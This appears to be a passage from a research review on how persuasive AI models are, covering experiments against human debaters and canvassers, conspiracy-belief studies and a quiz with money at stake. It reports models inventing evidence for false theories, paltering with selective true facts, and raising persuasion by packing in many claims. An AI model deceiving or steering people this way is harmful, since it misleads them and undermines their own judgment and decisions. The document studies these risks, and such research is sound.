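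The recruiters and captors also asked a great deal of people who had reason to be wary. Joining the church full-time meant leaving a job and a home, and the prisoners knew that their lecturers were the enemy. Sperber and colleagues' theory predicts that persuasion will usually fail in those conditions. An AI assistant would more often have its user's trust, and its aim might be much smaller, such as getting the minister's signature on a routine appointment. The closest human parallel is a trusted friend or spouse who makes modest requests over many years. That kind of influence is hard to measure because people tend to choose friends and partners who already agree with them.

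## Whether persuasive skill has a ceiling

Sceptics who compare persuasion to noughts and crosses expect AI's persuasive skill to level off soon, even as AI becomes more capable. If they are right, each new generation of models should change people's minds about as much as the last, and none should do much better than a skilled person. Until about 2025, the evidence seemed to fit this view. Since then, AI models have been more persuasive in text conversations than every group of people researchers have compared them with, though most of the effect on people's views wears off within months.

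### Early signs of parity

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models directly with human persuaders. The studies used different scales, so the meta-analysis converted each result into standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. On average the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference is about half a point, and probably less than three.

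This result could come from a ceiling that humans and AI had both reached, or from a mixture of successes and failures. The seven studies did differ a great deal. They tested models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message rather than a conversation. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, while a conversation with it shifted them by about 9. Hölbling and colleagues also found that conversations were more persuasive after adjusting for the model and the topic. But they estimated five effects from twelve results, and the same analysis found GPT-3 models more persuasive than GPT-4 ones, so the finding about conversations may partly reflect chance.

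*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is one of the seven studies. Its 900 participants each debated GPT-4 or another participant online for about ten minutes, arguing for a randomly assigned side. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Without these details, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as people were. When GPT-4 had them, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81 per cent higher than in debates between two people.

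The paper's headline figure of 64.4 per cent is the same result, odds of 1.81 to 1, expressed as a probability. Suppose one person debates the personalised GPT-4, another debates a human, and one ends up agreeing with their opponent more than the other does. About 64 times in 100, it will be the person who debated GPT-4. The figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 64 per cent of people. In every condition except the personalised one, participants tended to move away from their opponent and towards the side they had been told to argue.

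The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal details than without them. In September 2026, the team withdrew that conclusion in an *Author Correction* because of a calculation error (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4 still did better with the details, but the difference could be due to chance. Human debaters did not measurably benefit from the same information.

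The limit on the length of GPT-4's arguments matters more for the question of a ceiling. The researchers told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and its human opponents wrote more. Later experiments suggest that this brevity was a serious handicap.

### What made models more persuasive

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were large enough to compare many ways of making a model more persuasive. They covered 707 political issues, so the results are unlikely to depend on a few unusual topics. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points, and the table shows how much various changes added.

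| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size | 3.5 |
| Sending the best of at least 12 possible replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on 9,000 successful conversations | 0.3, possibly none |
| Instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
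| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The first row measures model size by the computing power used in initial training, which depends on how big the model is and how much text it learns from. Each tenfold increase added about the same number of points, so each further point required far more computing power than the last. The researchers estimated the effect of the best models at the time to be about 10.6 points. If the trend continued, reaching 30 points through size alone would take about twelve more tenfold increases, or a trillion times the computing power. If size were the only way to improve, this would be a practical ceiling, though not a strict one.

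Post-training, in which developers shape how a model behaves after it has learned from text, mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart seem to have differed only in their post-training, and the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. The trend predicts a smaller gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are thought to be much larger.

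The researchers then tried post-training aimed at persuasion. They trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At every turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. People who see persuasion as an optimisation problem have this method in mind. It made a small open model that could run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, but raised the persuasiveness of the commercial models by only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that those models write more consistent replies, which leaves less to choose from. They also let the reward model choose only among replies that followed the same strategy, and think it could do better with a wider choice.

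Giving the models information about each participant made them only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and their explanation of it, and the researchers trained others with nine further facts, such as age and party. No method added as much as 1 point. This counts against the idea that an AI could win over nearly everyone by tailoring its style to each listener. People seem to have responded mostly to the same arguments. However, the reward models had only about a dozen facts about each person, and the experiments didn't test an AI that had read years of someone's messages, which would have far more information to use.

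Telling the model to concentrate on facts worked best of the eight strategies. Two others, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. Deep canvassing had worked door-to-door in Florida, but an AI may be bad at it because it has no experiences of its own to share, or the method may suit questions of prejudice better than most questions of policy.

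The researchers estimated that combining all the best methods would shift people's views by an average of 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. Those are large effects for one conversation, but someone who started at 20 on the agreement scale and moved 26.1 points would finish at about 46, still slightly opposed.

### The cost in accuracy

An automated system, which the researchers checked against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. But the most persuasive combinations were less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent when its instructions emphasised facts and evidence. When the researchers combined all the most persuasive methods, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

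A possible explanation is that a model that keeps adding claims eventually runs out of reliable ones. *How do AI models persuade?* gives this explanation, and it comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work. Falsehoods would then be a by-product of making many claims, and one experiment supports this view. When the researchers told a large open model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims than it did under the ordinary instruction to use facts, but it was no more persuasive.

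### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

By late 2025, newer models had begun to persuade people more effectively than real campaign material. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. In an earlier study, Chen, Kalla and others had found no significant difference between an older model and human persuasion.

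One question was whether immigrants in the United States illegally should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3. The other question was whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, and the persuaders argued against it. Chatbots shifted 13.6 per cent of people. The video for this question was blank because of a technical fault, so the researchers took a result from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants. They estimated that an advertisement would have shifted 5.9 per cent.

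Part of the chatbots' advantage may come from time, since a seven-turn conversation takes much longer than a short video. Both were far more persuasive than the 2016 presidential advertisements, probably because their subject was policy rather than a vote for president.

In the second experiment, the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 percentage points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models much more persuasive, but their experiments don't test this very directly. The newer models in the second experiment did not do visibly better than those in the first, but the participants and the direction of the argument also differed, so the results are hard to compare.

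They also found that telling models to concentrate on facts made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. They rated conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with how much people changed their minds. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association, possibly because a chatbot is more likely to suggest one to someone who is already changing their mind.

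### Champions, canvassers and AI

An advertisement can't answer questions, so beating one is a fairly easy test. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders, who can answer them. Their paper first appeared in June, and a later version has a new title, some revised figures and an added follow-up survey. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with either a person or an AI, without being told which. The first three experiments measured opinions, and the table shows how far each group of persuaders shifted those opinions.

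| Persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of a survey panel | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament took three weeks and began with 1,154 people. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They knew the issues three weeks in advance, did about eight hours of paid research each, and earned more the closer their results came to the AI's. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The AI's lead over the debaters was 4.6 points when three experiments were pooled, and 6.0 points when the debaters were compared only with the AI conversations in their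 own experiment.

No individual clearly beat the AI either. The highest estimate for any one person in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average. These estimates are cautious because they pull each person's score towards their group's average. Without that adjustment, three of 318 results looked significantly better than the AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16.

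The coaching was meant to close the gap. In games such as chess and Go, players can improve by studying an AI that beats them. The returning debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI. They could talk to it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more fact-checkable claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only about 1 point, which may have been chance.

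Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies worked much better. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points in either direction.

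### Claim density

Speed and length seem to matter mainly because they allow more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. Listeners also felt that the restricted AI made weaker arguments and taught them less, though it seemed more human.

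This evidence makes claim density the likely mechanism but doesn't quite prove it. The restriction changed both message length and the time between messages, and 13 averages is a small sample. The researchers also can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include one that matters to a particular listener, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The last possibility would fit Maynard's worry about signals that a chatbot can produce without effort.

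Chen and colleagues' results are harder to explain if facts are what persuade, because telling GPT-5 to use facts halved its persuasive effect. The two teams measured different things, though, since a conversation can contain many checkable claims without naming a source or giving a figure. Some models may also follow the instruction by becoming dry and hard to read.

If claim density explains the AI's lead, it also suggests a limit to persuasion. Restricting the AI reduced its claims by about 25 and its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per claim. In the 2025 experiments, where conversations usually contained far fewer claims, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points. The experiments differed in other ways, but the lower figure is what we would expect if each new claim added less than the one before.

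Reading speed also limits how much an AI can tell someone in one conversation. The AI wrote about 1,900 words in an average conversation, which would take a typical adult around eight minutes to read, and half the conversations lasted less than 14 minutes. If it wrote twice as much, people would have to skim or spend the whole conversation reading. To have a larger effect in the same time, the AI would have to choose better what to say.

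### Opponents, money and time

Among initial opponents, 48 per cent switched to the persuader's side after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent, depending on the group, after talking with a human. The AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, which fits the theory of epistemic vigilance.

In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. People also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. But the AI's advantage was modest on whether people gave at all, which is the closest thing in these experiments to a yes-or-no decision. The share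 of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

In September 2026, the researchers asked 2,782 people from the first three experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so a large part of the loss may happen in the first few weeks. The people in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI's appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on what they gave.

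The AI's effect faded proportionally no more than the humans' did. The researchers had some reason to expect it to fade faster, because the AI's long, quick replies gave people less chance to argue back, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend not to last. The result makes it less likely that people were merely overwhelmed, or were telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

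How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on how soon people act on it. Someone seeking votes next spring would have to persuade people again before then. But the minister could dismiss her adviser on the afternoon of the conversation, and regretting it later would not undo the dismissal.

### How far this is from a foregone conclusion

The AI beat every group of people it faced, but it left about half of the initial opponents unconvinced. Its task was also easier than steering a minister would be, because it needed people only to change a survey answer or give up part of a pound they had just received.

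A steering party must also be able to get whichever answer it wants. The second experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to testing this, because the chatbots argued for each policy to its opponents and against it to its supporters. Averaged across the four models, they changed the minds of about 21 in 100 opponents and 10 in 100 supporters, beyond any who moved without a persuasive conversation. If a population were evenly split and people who already agreed with the AI kept their position, about 61 per cent would support the policy after the AI argued for it, and about 45 per cent after it argued against it. The AI would therefore determine the answers of roughly 16 people in 100, while a foregone conclusion requires nearly 100.

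People's failure to notice when the facts were wrong is more worrying. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether listeners thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (0.05). Inaccurate claims were linked as closely as accurate ones to listeners' sense of having learned a lot. A minister reading thirty-odd claims about a policy her adviser had recommended would probably not spot the wrong ones, though she would be better placed to judge claims about how he had behaved in her own office.

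But these false details supported debatable policies. A reasonable person could have taken either side of any of the ten issues, so the AI never had to defend a plainly untrue conclusion. Experiments on conspiracy beliefs better test whether an AI can do that.

### Why neither a ceiling nor endless growth follows

If there is a ceiling, the models tested in 2025 had not reached it. When told to focus on facts, models had an average effect of 10.6 points in the 2025 experiments, and newer models averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments of 2026. Some of that increase may have come from the issues, which the debaters had picked.

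Tadepalli sees a clear trajectory, in which AI caught up with ordinary persuaders a couple of years ago and now beats the best people available. Some of that trajectory probably comes from changes in the experiments. GPT-4 matched ordinary people when it could write only a sentence or two at a time, and the models of 2026 matched coached debaters when they had to write at human length and speed. Matching champions is more impressive than matching strangers from a survey panel, so the models had very likely improved. But GPT-4 might have pulled ahead sooner if researchers had let it write as much as it liked. In that case, part of the apparent growth in skill is an advantage in volume that AI had from the start and can't increase much further.

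An AI that beats everyone in these experiments might still not beat the best persuaders alive. Linch distinguishes typical professionals from the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion, and puts truly superhuman persuasion above both. The debaters and canvassers, who are used to winning over judges and talking on doorsteps, had to type to strangers and could not paste in prepared text. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might someone the listener already knows and trusts.

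The signs of diminishing returns come from equally narrow conditions. All the participants were taking online surveys and might not choose to have such conversations otherwise. The AI had one text conversation with each person about each issue, and usually knew little or nothing about the person. In 2026 the researchers used general-purpose models that companies had already released, with instructions but no extra training in persuasion. Their 2025 attempt at such training used far less data than a large company could collect from its own users. A model trained mainly to persuade might find much better things to say in the same 14 minutes, or it might gain as little as the commercial models did from the reward model.

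## Whether firmly held beliefs give way, and only to the truth

The experiments with debaters and canvassers used policies that reasonable people could support or oppose. Conspiracy theories are a harder test of persuasion. Many psychologists think people believe them to satisfy a need for control or certainty, or to fit in with a group, in which case evidence should make little difference. Most of the theories are also false, so researchers can compare an AI that argues for the truth with one that argues against it. If people gave way only to the truth, an AI could correct their mistaken beliefs, but nobody could use it to steer them to a chosen outcome regardless of the facts.

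### Talking believers out of a theory

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, condensed each answer into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The study dropped anyone who rated it below 50. The AI then received the participant's reasons and rating, with instructions to argue the participant out of the theory. The two exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, and the participant rated the same sentence again. A control group talked to the AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

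The study was designed around each person's own reasons, because people who believe the same theory often rely on different evidence. A leaflet about the September 11 attacks might explain how fire weakened the towers to someone whose doubts are all about the Pentagon, whereas the AI could respond to each person's particular doubts.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. Their belief dropped by about 21 per cent from its starting level, compared with 1 per cent in the control group. In a second, larger experiment, the gap was 12.3 points and the drop about 19 per cent. In the first experiment, 27.4 per cent of those who had discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. The conversation therefore led about 25 in 100 believers to doubt their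 theory, but nearly three-quarters of those who had it did not cross the midpoint.

The effect hardly changed over the next two months. About 14 per cent of participants did not complete the later surveys, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. By contrast, the AI's effect on policy opinions mostly wore off within months, possibly because people keep hearing both sides of a policy debate, whereas someone who learns that a favourite piece of evidence was mistaken can't easily rely on it again.

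Firmly held beliefs gave way less. Among people who said the theory was extremely important to their understanding of the world, the conversations reduced belief by 5.8 points, with a margin of error from almost zero to 11.4. Among people who believed nearly all of 15 other popular conspiracy theories, belief still fell by about 9 points. The conversations also slightly reduced belief in theories that nobody had mentioned, and made people more willing to argue with or ignore those who shared their old view. They did not measurably change people's intentions to protest in support of the theory.

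These figures come from the original paper, which contained errors. In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern, which alerts readers while a journal looks into a problem. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening rules in the paper did not match those in the analysis, and that a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers released corrected data that September in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The first experiment now has 748 participants, down from 774, and the second has 1,346. The summary published with the corrected data still gives a fall in belief of about 20 per cent that lasted two months, though some detailed figures may have shifted. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result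 in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

Later studies extended the method to beliefs that people might be expected to defend strongly. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced belief in such theories among Americans who held them, and improved attitudes to Jews among participants who had started with unfavourable ones. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) applied the method to theories about the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump, only days after it happened.

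### Facts, manners and labels

The evidence mostly suggests that people changed their minds because of the facts the AI gave them, not because it was patient and polite. *Just the Facts* compared eight versions of the conversation among 1,297 people. The AI did much worse without evidence or reasoned argument, but most of the other changes made little difference. Rand told the NZ Herald that corrections "without the niceties" had worked just as well.

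Facts also did as well as an appeal to people's values. *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026) describes two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. In one version the AI tailored its information to each person's claim, and in another it tailored its case to their values. Both versions reduced people's confidence in the claim, with no significant difference between them. Both worked better than a plain statement that the claim was wrong, so people were not simply taking the AI's word for it.

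According to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly gave the AI's rational, evidence-based approach as the reason. These self-reports are weaker support, because people can be wrong about why they changed their minds, and few would want to say that flattery persuaded them.

The method also does not depend on special trust in machines, because *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that it works even when people think the AI is human. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* goes further, concluding in its full title that chatbots succeed "despite" being perceived as AI. Still, people in the original experiments who trusted AI or public institutions more also changed their minds more.

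All this suggests that people were weighing evidence, and the evidence was good. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of GPT-4 Turbo's claims and rated 127 of them true and one misleading. About 1 per cent of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not detectably fall. But they were very few, and the AI may have argued less forcefully against something true. To find out whether people can tell true claims from false ones, researchers needed an AI that would argue just as hard for a falsehood.

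### Talking people into a theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. They chose unsure people because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many ways, which would have made the comparison unfair. A fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false. The AI was allowed to lie in every study except the third.

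There was no control group because people in earlier experiments who talked about unrelated subjects had barely changed their beliefs. The table shows the average change in belief on the same 100-point scale.

| AI | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, as released | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
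| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o could lie, it was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them. Removing its safeguards made little difference, because the released version already promoted the theories in 97 per cent of the conversations where the researchers asked it to. One participant was unsure whether the government was controlling people's behaviour with "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly hidden in the trails behind aircraft. GPT-4o backed the idea with invented evidence, and the participant's confidence in it rose from 49 to 99 per cent.

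These are the clearest results so far on whether an AI can persuade people of either side of a question. Claude, Gemini and Grok each left people about 40 points apart, on average, depending on which side the model was assigned. Across all the studies, the estimated gap ranged from 17.5 points among the quarter of people who were hardest to move to 39.1 among the easiest quarter. People who trusted AI were easier to move in both directions. Frequent users were harder to move, which counts against Maynard's suggestion that sophisticated users may be the most vulnerable. Even though these participants had said beforehand that they didn't know what to believe, the gap was well short of what a foregone conclusion would require.

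The truth did have an advantage in producing large shifts. In the first study, 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. The AI's arguments for the theory more often produced small shifts, persuading many people that there might be something in it. A smaller number gave the theory up almost entirely after hearing the arguments against it.

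Participants did not seem to find the lying AI suspicious. In the first two studies, they rated it as more informative and less adversarial than the AI that told them the theory was false, and thought its arguments were stronger. This may be partly because they had picked theories they half believed, so the lying AI was agreeing with what they already suspected. But when the researchers pooled all four studies and counted only conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, participants rated the AI arguing against the theory slightly higher.

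### When the AI has to be accurate

In the third study, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It remained about as good at refuting conspiracy theories but became roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting them.

Some of this reduction came from GPT-4o rather than from the listeners. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. But even when GPT-4o did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64 per cent as large as when it was allowed to lie.

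That remaining effect shows that an AI can mislead people while saying mostly true things. It can emphasise suspicious details, leave out the context that explains them, or put two facts side by side so that they seem connected. Researchers call this paltering. The minister's folder of genuine documents works the same way. A rule requiring the AI to give her a fair picture would therefore protect her more than a rule against false statements.

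GPT-5.2 came closer to following the second kind of rule, without being told to be truthful. It tried to promote the theory in only 21 per cent of the conversations where the researchers asked it to, and argued against the theory in most of the others. Belief fell by 14 points on average among the people it was supposed to convince. A developer can therefore build a capable model that mostly refuses this kind of steering, but that offers no protection against someone who uses another company's model or trains their own.

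### Corrections and public posts

People who had talked to the lying AI later learned that it had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people about 6 points more sceptical than at the start. The participant who had become 99 per cent confident about chemtrails ended at 10 per cent. When the AI had argued against a theory, correcting it did not undo its effect.

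This is good news for anyone who hears both sides, as the minister would if her adviser could reply. But the test favoured the correction, which came immediately, went unanswered, and came with an admission that the first AI had lied. A steering party would try to speak last, an order the experiments did not test, and might accuse the honest source of lying.

The fourth study also asked people to write a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. The posts were not real because the researchers did not want to put more conspiracy theories online. Among people who heard the case against a theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Hearing the case for a theory had much less effect. Claude and Grok each raised the share who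 would post in support by less than 9 points, and these increases could have been due to chance.

People were evidently more cautious about repeating a doubtful claim than about believing it, perhaps because sharing something false can damage their reputation. This caution would slow the spread of a falsehood from person to person, but it would not help much when an AI can talk to everyone directly or when the decision is private.

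### A quiz with money at stake

Conspiracy theories are unusual beliefs, and people lose nothing by changing how they rate them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion toward both true and false answers, on questions where people lost money if they were misled. The paper first appeared with Philipp Schoenegger as lead author, and the revised version adds a second AI model and a fuller account of where the AI's advantage comes from.

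Participants took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. The first experiment's questions covered trivia, illusions, and future events. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, who was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers gave the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

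Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5 per cent of the time and a human persuader's answer 59.9 per cent of the time. When the answer being argued for was wrong, they chose it 46 per cent of the time with Claude and 35 per cent with a person. Many would have chosen the right answer without any persuasion, which makes the truth look more persuasive in these figures than it was. The table therefore gives the persuasion rate among only those people who would otherwise have answered differently, calculated from the paper's average scores.

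| Persuader | Arguing for | Correct without a persuader | Correct with one | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Right answer | 70.2% | 82.4% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wrong answer | 70.2% | 55.1% | 22% |
| People | Right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 26% |
| People | Wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3 | Right answer | 75.3% | 83.6% | 34% |
| DeepSeek v3 | Wrong answer | 75.3% | 57.8% | 23% |

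By this measure, every kind of persuader was still more effective when arguing for the truth. This may be more because of what people already knew than how well they judged the arguments. People who would have chosen the wrong answer were often guessing, so they had little reason to resist, while many who would have chosen the right answer knew it was right. Even so, Claude lowered people's scores slightly more than it raised them, because people would have answered more questions correctly than incorrectly without persuasion, which left more room for scores to fall.

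In the follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than people overall. It did better only when arguing for wrong answers. This weakens any general claim that language models beat people with a financial incentive to persuade, though the comparison is rough because the human persuaders came from the earlier experiment.

Claude's lead over human persuaders also shrank as the quiz went on. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about 1 point with each further question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. The lead shrank mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers. Human persuaders did no worse at the end than at the beginning.

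Liu and colleagues found signs that people were learning to distrust the AI. When quiz takers stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer after Claude argued for the wrong one, they had probably noticed that it was unreliable. They then followed its advice less often, with the rate dropping from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. People who know more will catch more errors and also need less advice, which could explain some of the difference. But there was no such drop with human persuaders, so knowledge probably isn't the whole explanation. The models also repeated the same rhetorical patterns more than people did, which may have given them away.

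But Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so quiz takers had far more chances to catch it than the minister would with an adviser that rarely lied.

### Voters in three countries

Elections combine firm preferences with facts that people can check. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election.

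In the United States, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, AIs moved opposing voters by around 10 points. The 3.9-point effect is about three times that of the 2016 advertisements Coppock and colleagues tested. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they already knew so much about both candidates, as Kalla and Broockman would expect late in a general election. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

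Arguments about policy that used facts and evidence worked better than arguments about the candidates' personalities. But some of the AI's claims were inaccurate, and in all three countries it made more inaccurate claims when it supported the candidate on the political right (Nature Asia, 2025). In a commentary, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai argued that AI can spread errors unevenly even when instructed to stay truthful, because of imbalances in what the models "know".

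In the American experiment, the AI that supported Harris was both more accurate and more persuasive. This doesn't show that accuracy made it more persuasive, because the two versions talked to different voters about different candidates. But the experiments do show that a campaign's AI could make false claims without being told to lie, and that voters who heard them could still move towards the campaign's candidate.

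### Evidence or the look of it

Rand, who worked on both the conspiracy and voter experiments, told Science News that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The table of conspiracy results supports this. Claude told the fewest lies of the three newer models and had the largest effect when promoting a theory, while Gemini told the most and had the smallest. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but if lying were a great advantage, it should have shown up here.

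People may have shifted their beliefs because they responded to evidence, as open vigilance predicts. Or they may have responded to something that only looked like evidence, which any persuader with a language model can produce. The second explanation is closer to Maynard's worry.

Telling GPT-4o to be truthful made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but no worse at refuting them. It wrote just as fluently with the instruction as without it, and conversations still contained about 12 substantive claims. Accurate claims rarely make a strong case for something false, so people must have been responding to what the claims would prove if they were true, not only to how the claims looked.

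People mostly could not tell which claims were true. When an AI was free to invent evidence for a false theory, listeners treated that evidence much as they treated real evidence against one. Lying made up for the false theory's lack of evidence more than it gave the theory an advantage over the truth. This is a failure of vigilance, but a narrower one than gullibility, because the listeners reasoned sensibly from what they heard and had no easy way to check it during the conversation.

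Style may still make matters worse. In the quiz, Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more than human persuaders did, and this seemed to account for a small part of its advantage. Researchers at Penn State found that people trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even when its information is badly wrong (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). They also found that tools for verifying an answer can make users more sceptical, as we would expect if the main problem is that people can't check claims as they read them.

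The truth's advantage therefore depends largely on the persuader and on what the listener can check. The advantage was clear when the AI had to be accurate, and in the quiz, where many people already knew the answer, but it almost disappeared, on average, when an AI that was free to lie talked to people who were unsure.

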